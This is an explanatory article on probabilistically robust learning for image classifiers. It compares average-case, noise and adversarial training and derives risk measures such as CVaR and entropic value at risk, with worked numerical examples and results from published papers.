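# Probabilistically robust learning: balancing average-case and worst-case performance

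## Average-case training, worst-case training and what each costs

Probabilistically robust learning trains machine-learning models, so far mostly image classifiers, to stay correct under most, rather than all, small changes to their input. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) introduced it under that name as a middle way between two older kinds of training. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on unaltered data. It produces accurate models, but an attacker can defeat them with changes too small for a person to see. Adversarial training minimizes the error under the most damaging change that a search can find, and the resulting models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. In probabilistically robust learning, the model may fail on a stated share of the possible changes, say 1%, but should be right on the rest.

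### Two kinds of risk

A classifier is a function $h$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, its pixel values) and returns a label. A loss $\ell(h(x), y)$ puts a number on how badly the answer misses the true label $y$. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives no hint of how to improve the model, and practitioners train with a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right label. If the pairs $(x, y)$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the standard risk of $h$ is its expected loss:

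$$\mathrm{SR}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big]$$

Under the 0-1 loss this is just the error rate, and clean accuracy is one minus it. Nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$, so nobody can compute the standard risk exactly. Empirical risk minimization uses the average over $N$ training examples in its place, and picks the best $h$ from some class $\mathcal{H}$ (for instance, all settings of the weights of a given neural network):

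$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_j), y_j)$$

Now let the input change. The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains every change $\delta$ under consideration, and the model receives $x+\delta$ in place of $x$. Rotations or blurs would be possible choices, but most of the literature uses a simple box, $\Delta = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$, which mathematicians call an $\ell_\infty$ ball. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is $\varepsilon = 8/255$: each colour value may move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The adversarial risk is the expected loss when every input receives the worst change in the set:

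$$\mathrm{AR}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell(h(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

One can also draw the changes at random. That takes a perturbation distribution $\mathfrak{r}$ over $\Delta$, for example the uniform one. Noise training looks for the $h$ with the smallest loss averaged over examples and random draws alike:

$$R_{\text{noise}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\ \delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\;\ell(h(x+\delta), y)$$

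In practice this means adding fresh random noise to the training examples on each pass. Robey and colleagues date the technique to work by Holmstrom and Koistinen in 1992. Noise training is still average-case training. It differs from adversarial training only in taking an expectation over $\delta$ instead of a maximum. The mean can't exceed the maximum but can be far below it, so a model can have a small noise-averaged loss and a very high adversarial risk.

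### Searching for the worst change

Adversarial training is a minimization wrapped around a maximization. With $\theta$ for the weights of the network and $L$ for its loss, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x_j+\delta, y_j)$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defence as the two halves of this one problem: the attacker works on the inner maximum, and whoever trains the model works on the outer minimum. For a deep network the inner problem has no neat solution, because the loss is a bumpy function of $\delta$ with many local peaks. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). On the $\ell_\infty$ box it goes like this:

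1. Start at the clean input $x$, or at a random point of the box around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, holding the weights fixed. For each pixel value the gradient's sign tells which direction raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: if a value has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from where it began, put it back at the nearest allowed value.
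5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the result.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The sign appears because of the shape of the box. Near any point the loss is roughly linear, and a linear function on a box is largest at a corner, where every coordinate has moved as far as it may in its own best direction. The older fast gradient sign method jumps to that corner in a single step of size $\varepsilon$. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient on the way, so it can follow a loss surface that bends. (The name says descent although the loss goes up; it is descent on the negative loss.)

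For each batch of training examples, the search runs against the current weights, and then one ordinary training step updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs. This update makes the old perturbations out of date, so the search has to start again. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step search takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

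PGD may also fail to find the worst perturbation, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

### What average-case training leaves open

On CIFAR-10, the network that Robey and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified 94.38% of clean test images correctly, and 1.25% once PGD had perturbed them within 8/255. Noise training did no better, with 94.21% and 1.08%. (The share of test inputs that a model still gets right under such a search is its adversarial accuracy.)

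The ordinarily trained network was also tested on 100 perturbations per image, drawn uniformly at random from the same box, and it was right 91.31% of the time. So for most images there is a perturbation that makes the network fail, but a random draw seldom finds one. The compromise between average-case and worst-case training is based on this observation. It also explains why noise training achieves so little against PGD, since the damaging perturbations are too rare to affect an average much.

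### What worst-case training costs

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training and can also need more data. For some classes of models that ordinary learning can handle with a finite sample, no finite sample is enough to guarantee near-optimal adversarial risk.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial training produces a better model when there is enough time and data. It could be expected to, because training on the most confusing version of every example resembles an extreme form of data augmentation. They trained networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and a restricted version of ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training sets grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training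 reduced clean accuracy. On the full datasets, clean accuracy fell further as $\varepsilon$ increased.

They then built an artificial problem where the conflict is provably unavoidable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each equal to $\eta y$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where $\eta$ is tiny. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but averaging all $d$ of them shrinks the noise variance to $1/d$. With $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

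An adversary who may change each feature by $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, giving the weak features the same distribution as those of the other class. The strong feature is $\pm 1$, and so small a change cannot flip its sign. The theorem is that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\gamma$ has adversarial accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\gamma$. For $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% clean accuracy and 95% adversarial accuracy.

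To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak features in cases where $x_1$ is wrong. An attacked input whose $x_1$ is right looks exactly like one of those cases with the opposite label, so the classifier follows the weak features there too and misclassifies the input. More data won't help, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the adversarial error into two parts. A model fails under attack either because it was already wrong on the clean input, or because it was right but the input lies within reach of the decision boundary:

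$$\text{adversarial error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example in which the interval from 0 to 1 is cut into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has a clean error of 0%, but its adversarial error is 100% because every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error and an adversarial error of 50%. The paper's training method, TRADES, adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for changing the output between a clean input and its perturbed neighbour, and an adjustable weight sets the balance between the two terms.

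These constructions prove less about photographs than the papers' titles might suggest. In the striped example, an allowed perturbation can move a point into a stripe where the true label is different, so the adversarial risk penalizes a classifier for being correct, and one could fairly object that $\Delta$ is too big. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial problem rules out by assumption any classifier that is both very accurate and robust. The proofs show that data *can* force the trade-off, but the claim that real image data do so to some degree is empirical. Some of the early evidence for it came from outside these two papers. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites a comparison by Su and colleagues of 18 network architectures for ImageNet, in which the more accurate networks were more vulnerable.

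### The size of the gap now

The figures have improved a great deal since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's figure when a better-aimed attack beats it. These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as of April 2026:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
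| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES, radius 0.031) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| First place (published 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Highest clean accuracy (an ensemble) | 95.23% | 68.06% |

The leading model is by Bartoldson and colleagues, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

The leading model's accuracy of 93.68% isn't directly comparable with the 94.78% of the ordinarily trained model in the table, because the leading model is a much larger network and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of adversarial training by pairing each RobustBench model with an ordinarily trained model of the same or a similar architecture. Over 96 of the CIFAR-10 models at this radius, clean accuracy was on average 7.59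 points lower than in the paired model. For the 41 pairs with exactly the same architecture, the average gap was 7.92 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 13.96 points over the ten pairs with exactly the same architecture. These numbers are rough because the reference accuracies come from published papers and public code with varying training recipes, but no robust model in the CIFAR-10 group at 8/255 was more accurate than its paired model.

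The leaderboard also shows that a search for adversarial perturbations can miss some that work. Bunzel gives 75.28% as the adversarial accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 model, but this is the model's AutoAttack score. An attack adapted to the model's design lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. Even the best model fails on more than a quarter of the test images when an attack searches for the right perturbation.

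### Allowing rare failures

Researchers in other fields faced the same dilemma earlier and often resolved it by accepting failure in a few bad cases. Robey and colleagues name three forerunners. Chance-constrained optimization, which dates to Charnes and colleagues (1958), replaces a requirement that must always hold with one that must hold with at least a set probability, such as 99%. A firm that stocked for every conceivable level of demand, for example, would spend far too much on warehouses. In control theory, randomized methods such as those of Campi and Garatti (2008) sample conditions at random, design a controller that handles all the samples, and then bound the probability that it will fail under a new condition. Smoothed analysis, due to Spielman and Teng (2004), applies to algorithms that are slow on contrived inputs but fast on nearly all others. It adds a little random noise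 to the worst input and measures the expected running time. By that measure, the simplex method for linear programming is efficient, even though it can take exponential time in the worst case. All three approaches assume that a few rare events cause most of the difficulty and take up most of the resources.

The analogy with customer demand is weaker when an attacker chooses the perturbations, because nobody sets demand at the one level that ruins the firm. A classifier can be right on 99% of the perturbations around an image and still misclassify it every time under a PGD attack. Tolerating rare failures therefore makes most sense where the perturbations come from sensors, weather or wear rather than from someone choosing them.

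For a method between the extremes, Robey and colleagues set three demands. It should interpolate, striking a balance between clean and adversarial performance. A parameter that a person can interpret should control the balance precisely. And there should be a training algorithm that is computationally feasible. In their judgement earlier compromises met only the first demand: one could turn a knob, but its setting had no clear relation to how the model would behave. Their own knob is the tolerance $\rho$. Under the 0-1 loss, a model passes at an input if

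$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big] \le \rho$$

so that $\rho = 0.01$ means that it may fail on at most 1% of the perturbations, by probability, around that input. The pass-or-fail count gives no useful gradient, and to meet the third demand they had to replace it with a loss that a network can train on.

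## Objectives between the average and the maximum

Fix one input $x$ with its label $y$ and let only the perturbation vary. The loss is then a random number,

$$Z = \ell(h(x+\delta), y), \qquad \delta\sim\mathfrak{r}$$

and a training objective has to reduce its distribution to one figure before averaging over the examples. Noise training uses the mean of $Z$, and adversarial training uses the maximum. Statistics and financial mathematics offer several figures in between. They differ in how much a rare, large loss counts, and in whether the person who sets the parameter can tell what the setting will do.

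A small example makes the differences concrete. Suppose that there are only 100 possible perturbations, all equally likely. At some input, 95 of them produce a loss of 0.1, four produce a loss of 1, and one produces a loss of 5. The maximum is 5 and the mean is

$$\frac{95\times 0.1 + 4\times 1 + 1\times 5}{100} = 0.185$$

If the loss is cross-entropy, which is $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gives to the true label, the three losses correspond to probabilities of about 90%, 37% and 0.7%. A label with more than half the probability must be the model's top choice, so the model is right whenever the loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. It is therefore right on the 95 perturbations where the true label gets 90%. With ten classes, it is wrong on the one where the true label gets 0.7%, because the top label always has at least 10%. It may be right or wrong on the other four, since 37%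 may or may not be the largest of the ten probabilities.

### The $L^q$ norm

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, raise the loss to a power before averaging and undo the power afterwards:

$$\|Z\|_q = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[Z^q]\big)^{1/q}, \qquad q \ge 1$$

At $q=1$ this is the mean. As $q$ grows, the large losses dominate the average, and in the limit only the largest is left. In the example the $L^2$ norm is

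$$\sqrt{\frac{95\times 0.01 + 4\times 1 + 1\times 25}{100}} = \sqrt{0.2995} \approx 0.547$$

and more than four fifths of the sum under the root comes from a single perturbation. At $q=10$ the norm is 3.15, and at $q=100$ it is 4.77.

The value of $q$ controls how rare a high-loss region can be and still matter. If a share $s$ of the perturbations has a high loss $M$ and the rest have almost none, the norm is about $M s^{1/q}$. For a region with 1% of the probability, the norm reaches $M/2$ when $q$ is about 7. For a region with one millionth of the probability, it reaches $M/2$ when $q$ is about 20.

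Rice and colleagues use Gaussian noise to argue for objectives between the mean and the maximum. The maximum is meaningless in this case because a Gaussian perturbation can be arbitrarily large, so the worst one may lie arbitrarily far from $x$. The mean is too lenient because a random Gaussian draw is rarely a good attack. An intermediate $q$ gives some weight to damaging perturbations and almost none to extremely improbable ones.

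Estimating the norm for a large $q$ is hard, since random draws seldom land where the loss is high. Rice and colleagues get around this with an identity. Let $p_t$ be the distribution over perturbations whose density is proportional to $Z^t$ times that of $\mathfrak{r}$. Then

$$\ln \|Z\|_q = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}[\ln Z]\,dt$$

At $t=0$ the perturbations are drawn from $\mathfrak{r}$, and as $t$ rises they concentrate where the loss is high. The estimator raises $t$ in small steps from 0 to $q$, draws one perturbation at each step with a sampler that follows the gradient of the loss, and takes the geometric mean of the losses. For an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 at $q=1000$, it gave 4.991, compared with 1.216 for plain random sampling with as many steps. Since both methods tend to miss high losses, the higher estimate is the better one.

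These are their estimates for three networks on CIFAR-10, with perturbations drawn uniformly from a box of radius 0.03:

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Noise training has the lowest loss at $q=1$ and $q=10$, but adversarial training has the lowest from $q=100$ on. Even at $q=1000$, the ordinary network's norm is far below its loss under PGD, which fits the earlier observation that the damaging perturbations take up very little of the box.

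Training on the norm takes a lot of computation because each estimate requires a chain of gradient steps. Rice and colleagues trained networks on it on MNIST, using 50 steps per estimate. At $q=1000$, training with their sampler gave a norm of 0.684, compared with 1.268 for training with plain random sampling. Computation was a much bigger obstacle on CIFAR-10.

### The tilted loss

The second objective takes an exponential where the $L^q$ norm takes a power:

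$$T_t(Z) = \frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[e^{tZ}\big], \qquad t > 0$$

*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) and its longer successor, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), define the tilted loss over training examples, so that training can give more weight to the hard ones. Robey and colleagues apply the same formula to the perturbations of a single input. Decision theorists have used the formula since the 1970s, and *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) identifies it with the entropic risk function of Howard and Matheson (1972).

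As $t$ goes to 0 the tilted loss tends to the mean. It rises with $t$ and tends to the maximum as $t$ grows without limit. For the example at $t=1$,

$$T_1 = \ln\frac{95e^{0.1} + 4e + e^5}{100} = \ln 2.643 \approx 0.972$$

The tilted loss is 0.200 at $t=0.1$, 2.70 at $t=2$, and 4.54 at $t=10$. A share $s$ of perturbations with a high loss $M$ contributes about $M - \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{1}{s}$. The $L^q$ norm multiplies a rare high loss by a factor below one, whereas the tilted loss subtracts an amount that does not depend on $M$. The same $t$ therefore has different effects on losses of different scale. Doubling every loss in the example would double the $L^2$ norm but raise the tilted loss at $t=1$ from 0.972 to 5.40.

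Robey and colleagues report that the gradient becomes unstable at large $t$ when they train deep networks. This may be partly because random samples often miss the worst perturbation, which dominates the gradient at large $t$. The gradient of the tilted loss is a weighted average of the gradients at each perturbation, with weights proportional to $e^{tZ}$. In the example, the worst perturbation has 56% of the weight at $t=1$ and over 99% at $t=2$. A training step that draws 20 perturbations at random includes it only about 18% of the time, so the gradient changes abruptly from step to step.

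They criticize both $q$ and $t$ as parameters that are hard to interpret, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the criticism. The value of either objective gives only a loose upper bound on the share of failures. By Markov's inequality, the share of perturbations with a loss of at least $\ln 2$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]/(\ln 2)^2$. In the example, an $L^2$ norm of 0.547 therefore guarantees that the model misclassifies at most 62% of the perturbations, but the true figure is at most 5%. The same argument for the tilted loss at $t=1$ gives a bound above 100%.

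### The quantile loss

Robey and colleagues put the share itself into the objective. The maximum of $Z$ is the smallest number $u$ that no perturbation's loss exceeds. They relax "no perturbation" to "at most a share $\rho$ of perturbations":

$$Q_\rho(Z) = \min\big\{u : \mathbb{P}_{\delta}[Z > u] \le \rho\big\}$$

If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of $Z$, this is the $(1-\rho)$-quantile, $F^{-1}(1-\rho)$, called value at risk in finance. With the 0-1 loss, it reduces to the pass-or-fail test, with 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. At $\rho=0$ it is the essential supremum, which is the maximum ignoring any set of perturbations with probability zero. The essential supremum equals the true maximum if the loss is continuous and the distribution covers the whole perturbation set. It is also the upper limit of the $L^q$ norm and the tilted loss.

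In the example, the loss exceeds 0.1 on exactly 5% of perturbations, so $Q_{0.05} = 0.1$. For tolerances from 1% up to just under 5%, the quantile loss is 1, and below 1% it is 5.

The original paper contains two slips on this point. One formula equates the quantile loss with $F^{-1}(\rho)$, which conflicts with the paper's definition. At $\rho=0.01$ in the example, the definition gives 1 but $F^{-1}(0.01)$ gives 0.1, so the formula uses the lower end of the distribution instead of the upper end. The derivation also uses a strict inequality, $\mathbb{P}[Z\le u] > 1-\rho$. This would make $Q_{0.05}$ equal to 1 in the example, because the distribution function has a step at a height of exactly 0.95.

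The parameter is easy to interpret, but the objective doesn't depend on how severe the tolerated failures are. If the loss of 5 were 5,000, $Q_{0.05}$ would still be 0.1. The objective also changes in jumps and isn't convex. Suppose two models each have a loss of 1 on 4% of perturbations and 0 elsewhere, and they fail on different perturbations. At $\rho=0.05$, each has a quantile loss of 0. The average of their two losses is 0.5 on 8% of perturbations, so its quantile loss is 0.5. If the objective were convex, this value could not exceed the average of the two quantile losses, which is 0. *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods* (2022) describes the same defect in financial terms. Value at risk is not subadditive, so combining two positions can make the measured risk larger than the sum of their separate risks.

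Robey and colleagues also claim that, for a symmetric perturbation distribution, $\rho=1/2$ makes the quantile loss equal to the mean loss used in noise training. This is true only if the *losses* have the same mean and median, which symmetric perturbations do not guarantee. For example, if $\delta$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1 and the loss is $\delta^2$, the median loss is 1/4 and the mean is 1/3.

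### Conditional value at risk

For training, Robey and colleagues replace the quantile loss with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations. In the example the worst 5% are the four losses of 1 and the loss of 5, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(Z) = \frac{4\times 1 + 5}{5} = 1.8$$

The subscript is the tail share, whereas Robey and colleagues write the same quantity with the subscript $1-\rho$. CVaR equals the mean at $\rho=1$, where the tail is the whole distribution, and tends to the essential supremum as $\rho$ goes to 0. In between it varies continuously, with values of 0.27 at $\rho=0.5$, 0.95 at $\rho=0.1$ and 5 at $\rho=0.01$.

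Computing a tail mean seems to require sorting the losses first, but there is a formula that avoids it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(Z) = \min_{\alpha}\; G(\alpha), \qquad G(\alpha) = \alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[(Z-\alpha)_+\big]$$

where $(Z-\alpha)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $\alpha$, or 0 if it doesn't. The derivation has three steps.

1. Raise $\alpha$ slightly. The first term grows at rate 1. The excess $(Z-\alpha)_+$ shrinks at rate 1 on every perturbation whose loss is above $\alpha$, so the second term falls at rate $\mathbb{P}[Z>\alpha]/\rho$. The slope of $G$ is therefore $1 - \mathbb{P}[Z>\alpha]/\rho$.
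2. This slope is negative while more than a share $\rho$ of the losses lie above $\alpha$, and zero or positive afterwards. So $G$ reaches its minimum at the smallest $\alpha$ with $\mathbb{P}[Z>\alpha]\le\rho$, which is the quantile loss $Q_\rho$.
3. Put $\alpha = Q_\rho$ into $G$. The worst share $\rho$ consists of all losses above $Q_\rho$, topped up if necessary with losses equal to $Q_\rho$. Each is $Q_\rho$ plus its excess, and the excess is zero for the top-up. Their mean is therefore $Q_\rho + \frac{1}{\rho}\mathbb{E}[(Z-Q_\rho)_+]$, which is $G(Q_\rho)$.

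In the example, the mean excess at $\alpha=0.1$ is $(4\times 0.9 + 4.9)/100 = 0.085$, so the formula gives $0.1 + 0.085/0.05 = 1.8$. Any $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 gives the same result, because exactly 5% of the losses lie above it, which makes the slope zero. The formula gives 3.7 at $\alpha=0$ and 2.6 at $\alpha=2$.

The last step of the derivation also yields the bound. An excess is never negative, so

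$$Q_\rho(Z) \;\le\; Q_\rho(Z) + \frac{1}{\rho}\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-Q_\rho(Z))_+\big] \;=\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(Z)$$

and the gap is the average amount by which the tail exceeds the quantile. Robey and colleagues cite a result of Nemirovski and Shapiro (2007) that no convex upper bound on the quantile loss is tighter. The minimization over $\alpha$ is convex whatever the network looks like, so a training algorithm can approximate it from random draws with a few gradient steps.

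A low enough CVaR also guarantees that the model passes the original test. Suppose the CVaR of the cross-entropy loss at an input is below $\ln 2$. The quantile loss is then also below $\ln 2$, and by definition at most a share $\rho$ of perturbations have a loss above it. Every misclassified perturbation has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, so the model misclassifies at most a share $\rho$ of the perturbations.

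The converse is false. In the example, CVaR at $\rho=0.05$ is 1.8, well above $\ln 2$, yet the model passes because it misclassifies at most five perturbations in 100. One confident mistake is enough to push CVaR above $\ln 2$, since the loss of 5 alone contributes 1 to the average of the worst five.

### Entropic value at risk

A tolerance can also replace the obscure parameter $t$ of the tilted loss. Markov's inequality, applied to $e^{tZ}$, gives

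$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta}[Z\ge u] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[e^{tZ}]}{e^{tu}}$$

Set the right-hand side equal to $\rho$ and solve for $u$. The result is a level that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of perturbations. Each $t$ gives a different level, and the lowest of them is the entropic value at risk:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho(Z) = \inf_{t>0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[e^{tZ}]}{\rho} = \inf_{t>0}\Big\{T_t(Z) + \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{1}{\rho}\Big\}$$

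It is therefore the tilted loss plus a penalty that depends on the tolerance $\rho$. The user sets $\rho$, and $t$ is chosen by minimization. *RASR* (2022), which uses rewards and so reverses all the inequalities, calls it the tightest bound of this kind on value at risk and CVaR. In the example at $\rho=0.05$, the best $t$ is about 1.2 and the value is 3.88.

*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), on safe sequential decisions, gives the general ordering:

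$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(Z) \le \mathrm{EVaR}_\rho(Z) \le \operatorname{ess\,sup} Z$$

Entropic value at risk, too, equals the mean at $\rho=1$ and tends to the essential supremum as $\rho$ goes to 0.

To understand the ordering, imagine an opponent who can change the probabilities of the perturbations and wants the highest mean loss. CVaR is the highest mean loss this opponent can reach if no probability may grow by more than a factor of $1/\rho$. At $\rho=0.05$ the factor is 20, so each of the five worst perturbations goes from 1% to 20%. Entropic value at risk instead limits the relative entropy between the new distribution and the old one, a measure of how far apart they are, to $\ln(1/\rho)$. Any change within the first limit is also within the second, so the second opponent has more freedom and the value is higher. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) shows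 that the second opponent's best choice is to multiply each probability by $e^{tZ}$ and rescale. In the example this raises the worst perturbation from 1% to about 77%. Such an opponent can never give any probability to a perturbation whose original probability was zero.

*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, includes entropic value at risk among its training objectives. Its formulas mix the subscripts $\rho$ and $1-\rho$. If we read them literally at $\rho=0.05$, the tail share is 95%, and the example would give 0.41 instead of 3.88.

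The table collects the values, and the last column shows what happens if the single loss of 5 becomes 50:

| Objective | Setting | Value | With a largest loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 0.185 | 0.635 |
| $L^q$ norm | $q=2$ | 0.547 | 5.00 |
| Tilted loss | $t=1$ | 0.972 | 45.4 |
| Quantile loss | $\rho=0.05$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR | $\rho=0.05$ | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Entropic value at risk | $\rho=0.05$ | 3.88 | 38.4 |
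| Maximum | none | 5 | 50 |

The mean depends on every loss but gives rare ones little weight. The maximum ignores how rare the worst perturbation is and the losses on all the others. The quantile loss ignores the size of every loss beyond the quantile. CVaR ignores the size of the losses below the quantile, so the 95 small losses could all be zero and $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ would still be 1.8. The $L^q$ norm, the tilted loss and entropic value at risk use all the losses, but at strict settings one extreme loss largely determines the result. Every objective in the table except the true maximum ignores sets of perturbations that have probability zero.

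### Clean mistakes that cost nothing

The last omission matters because the clean input corresponds to the perturbation $\delta=0$, a single point that has probability zero under the uniform distribution on a ball. A model can therefore be wrong on the clean input without increasing the objective.

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, construct a classifier that gets half of the clean data wrong but has zero probabilistically robust risk, even at $\rho=0$. Half of the data sit at one point, with label 0, and half at another point to its right, with label 1. The two points are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and the perturbations are uniform on a disc of radius $\varepsilon$. The classifier assigns 0 to the left of the midpoint and 1 to the right, except that it assigns 1 exactly at the left data point. It therefore misclassifies that point, but it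 classifies almost every perturbation of either point correctly.

A neural network with a continuous output can't change its answer at one isolated point. With a positive tolerance $\rho$, however, the misclassified region can have some width. A thin spike of the wrong class can extend into the disc from outside and cover the data point, and the loss is still zero as long as the spike takes up less than a share $\rho$ of the disc.

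### Clean error plus a boundary term

The repair starts from the same split into clean error and boundary error that Zhang and colleagues used. Bungert and colleagues leave the clean error alone and relax only the boundary term. Their modified risk for two classes is

$$\text{clean error} + \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big[h(x)=y \ \text{ and }\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta}[h(x+\delta)\ne y] > \rho\big]$$

An input now costs 1 if the model gets it wrong when clean, and also if the model gets it right but fails on too many perturbations. For each input this amounts to taking the larger of the clean loss and the quantile loss. The same recipe extends to several classes and to other losses, and for training they again put CVaR in place of the quantile:

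$$\min_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max\big\{\ell(h(x),y),\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(Z)\big\}\Big]$$

They also generalize the boundary term, replacing pass-or-fail with a penalty $\Psi(s)$ that depends on the share $s$ of perturbations that the model gets wrong. The quantile loss corresponds to a step, 0 up to $s=\rho$ and 1 beyond it. For CVaR of the 0-1 loss, the function $G$ from the derivation above is piecewise linear with corners at $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$, where it equals $s/\rho$ and 1. The smaller of the two is the minimum, so the penalty is a ramp:

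$$\Psi_\rho(s) = \min\{s/\rho,\ 1\}$$

The ramp is the smallest concave function that lies above the step. Training with CVaR replaces the step with the ramp, so it still penalizes failures within the user's tolerance. At $\rho=0.05$, a model that fails on 1% of perturbations has a step penalty of 0 but a ramp penalty of 0.2.

Bungert and colleagues call the boundary term a probabilistic perimeter and prove that it has several properties of ordinary perimeters. If $\Psi$ is concave and non-decreasing with $\Psi(0)=0$, the term is zero when the classifier gives the same answer everywhere, and it satisfies the same inequality for unions and intersections as ordinary perimeters. If the decision boundary is smooth, the term divided by the radius $\varepsilon$ tends to the boundary's length (area in higher dimensions), weighted by the density of the data along it, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.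 Minimizing the modified risk therefore balances clean error against boundary length, and adversarial training makes the same kind of tradeoff when perturbations are symmetric and have a small radius.

The step penalty is an exception when the tolerance is one half or more. A correctly classified point close to a smooth boundary has less than half of the small ball around it on the wrong side, so the penalty never applies and the limiting perimeter is zero. With the ramp, the limiting perimeter stays positive.

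### Does a best classifier exist?

An objective can lack an optimal classifier, because a sequence of better and better classifiers may tend to something that is not a classifier. Robey and colleagues found an explicit optimum only for linear classifiers on Gaussian data. Bungert and colleagues illustrate the general difficulty with two data points of different classes whose balls overlap. They set the tolerance to 0.9 times the overlap's share of a ball. Any classifier that gives each class between 40% and 60% of the overlap then passes at both points, even if it divides the overlap into arbitrarily thin stripes. As the stripes get thinner, they average out to the value one half throughout the overlap. Rounding that value to a definite answer assigns the whole overlap to one class, and the classifier then fails at the other point. This problem has infinitely many solutions, so the example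 doesn't show that an optimum can fail to exist, but it does show where the usual existence proof breaks down.

For concave, non-decreasing penalties, which include the ramp, they prove that a best yes-or-no classifier exists for every data distribution, under both the original and the modified risk. The proof starts with soft classifiers, which output a number between 0 and 1. A best soft classifier exists by compactness. Because the penalty is concave, rounding that classifier's outputs at almost any threshold gives a yes-or-no classifier with the same risk.

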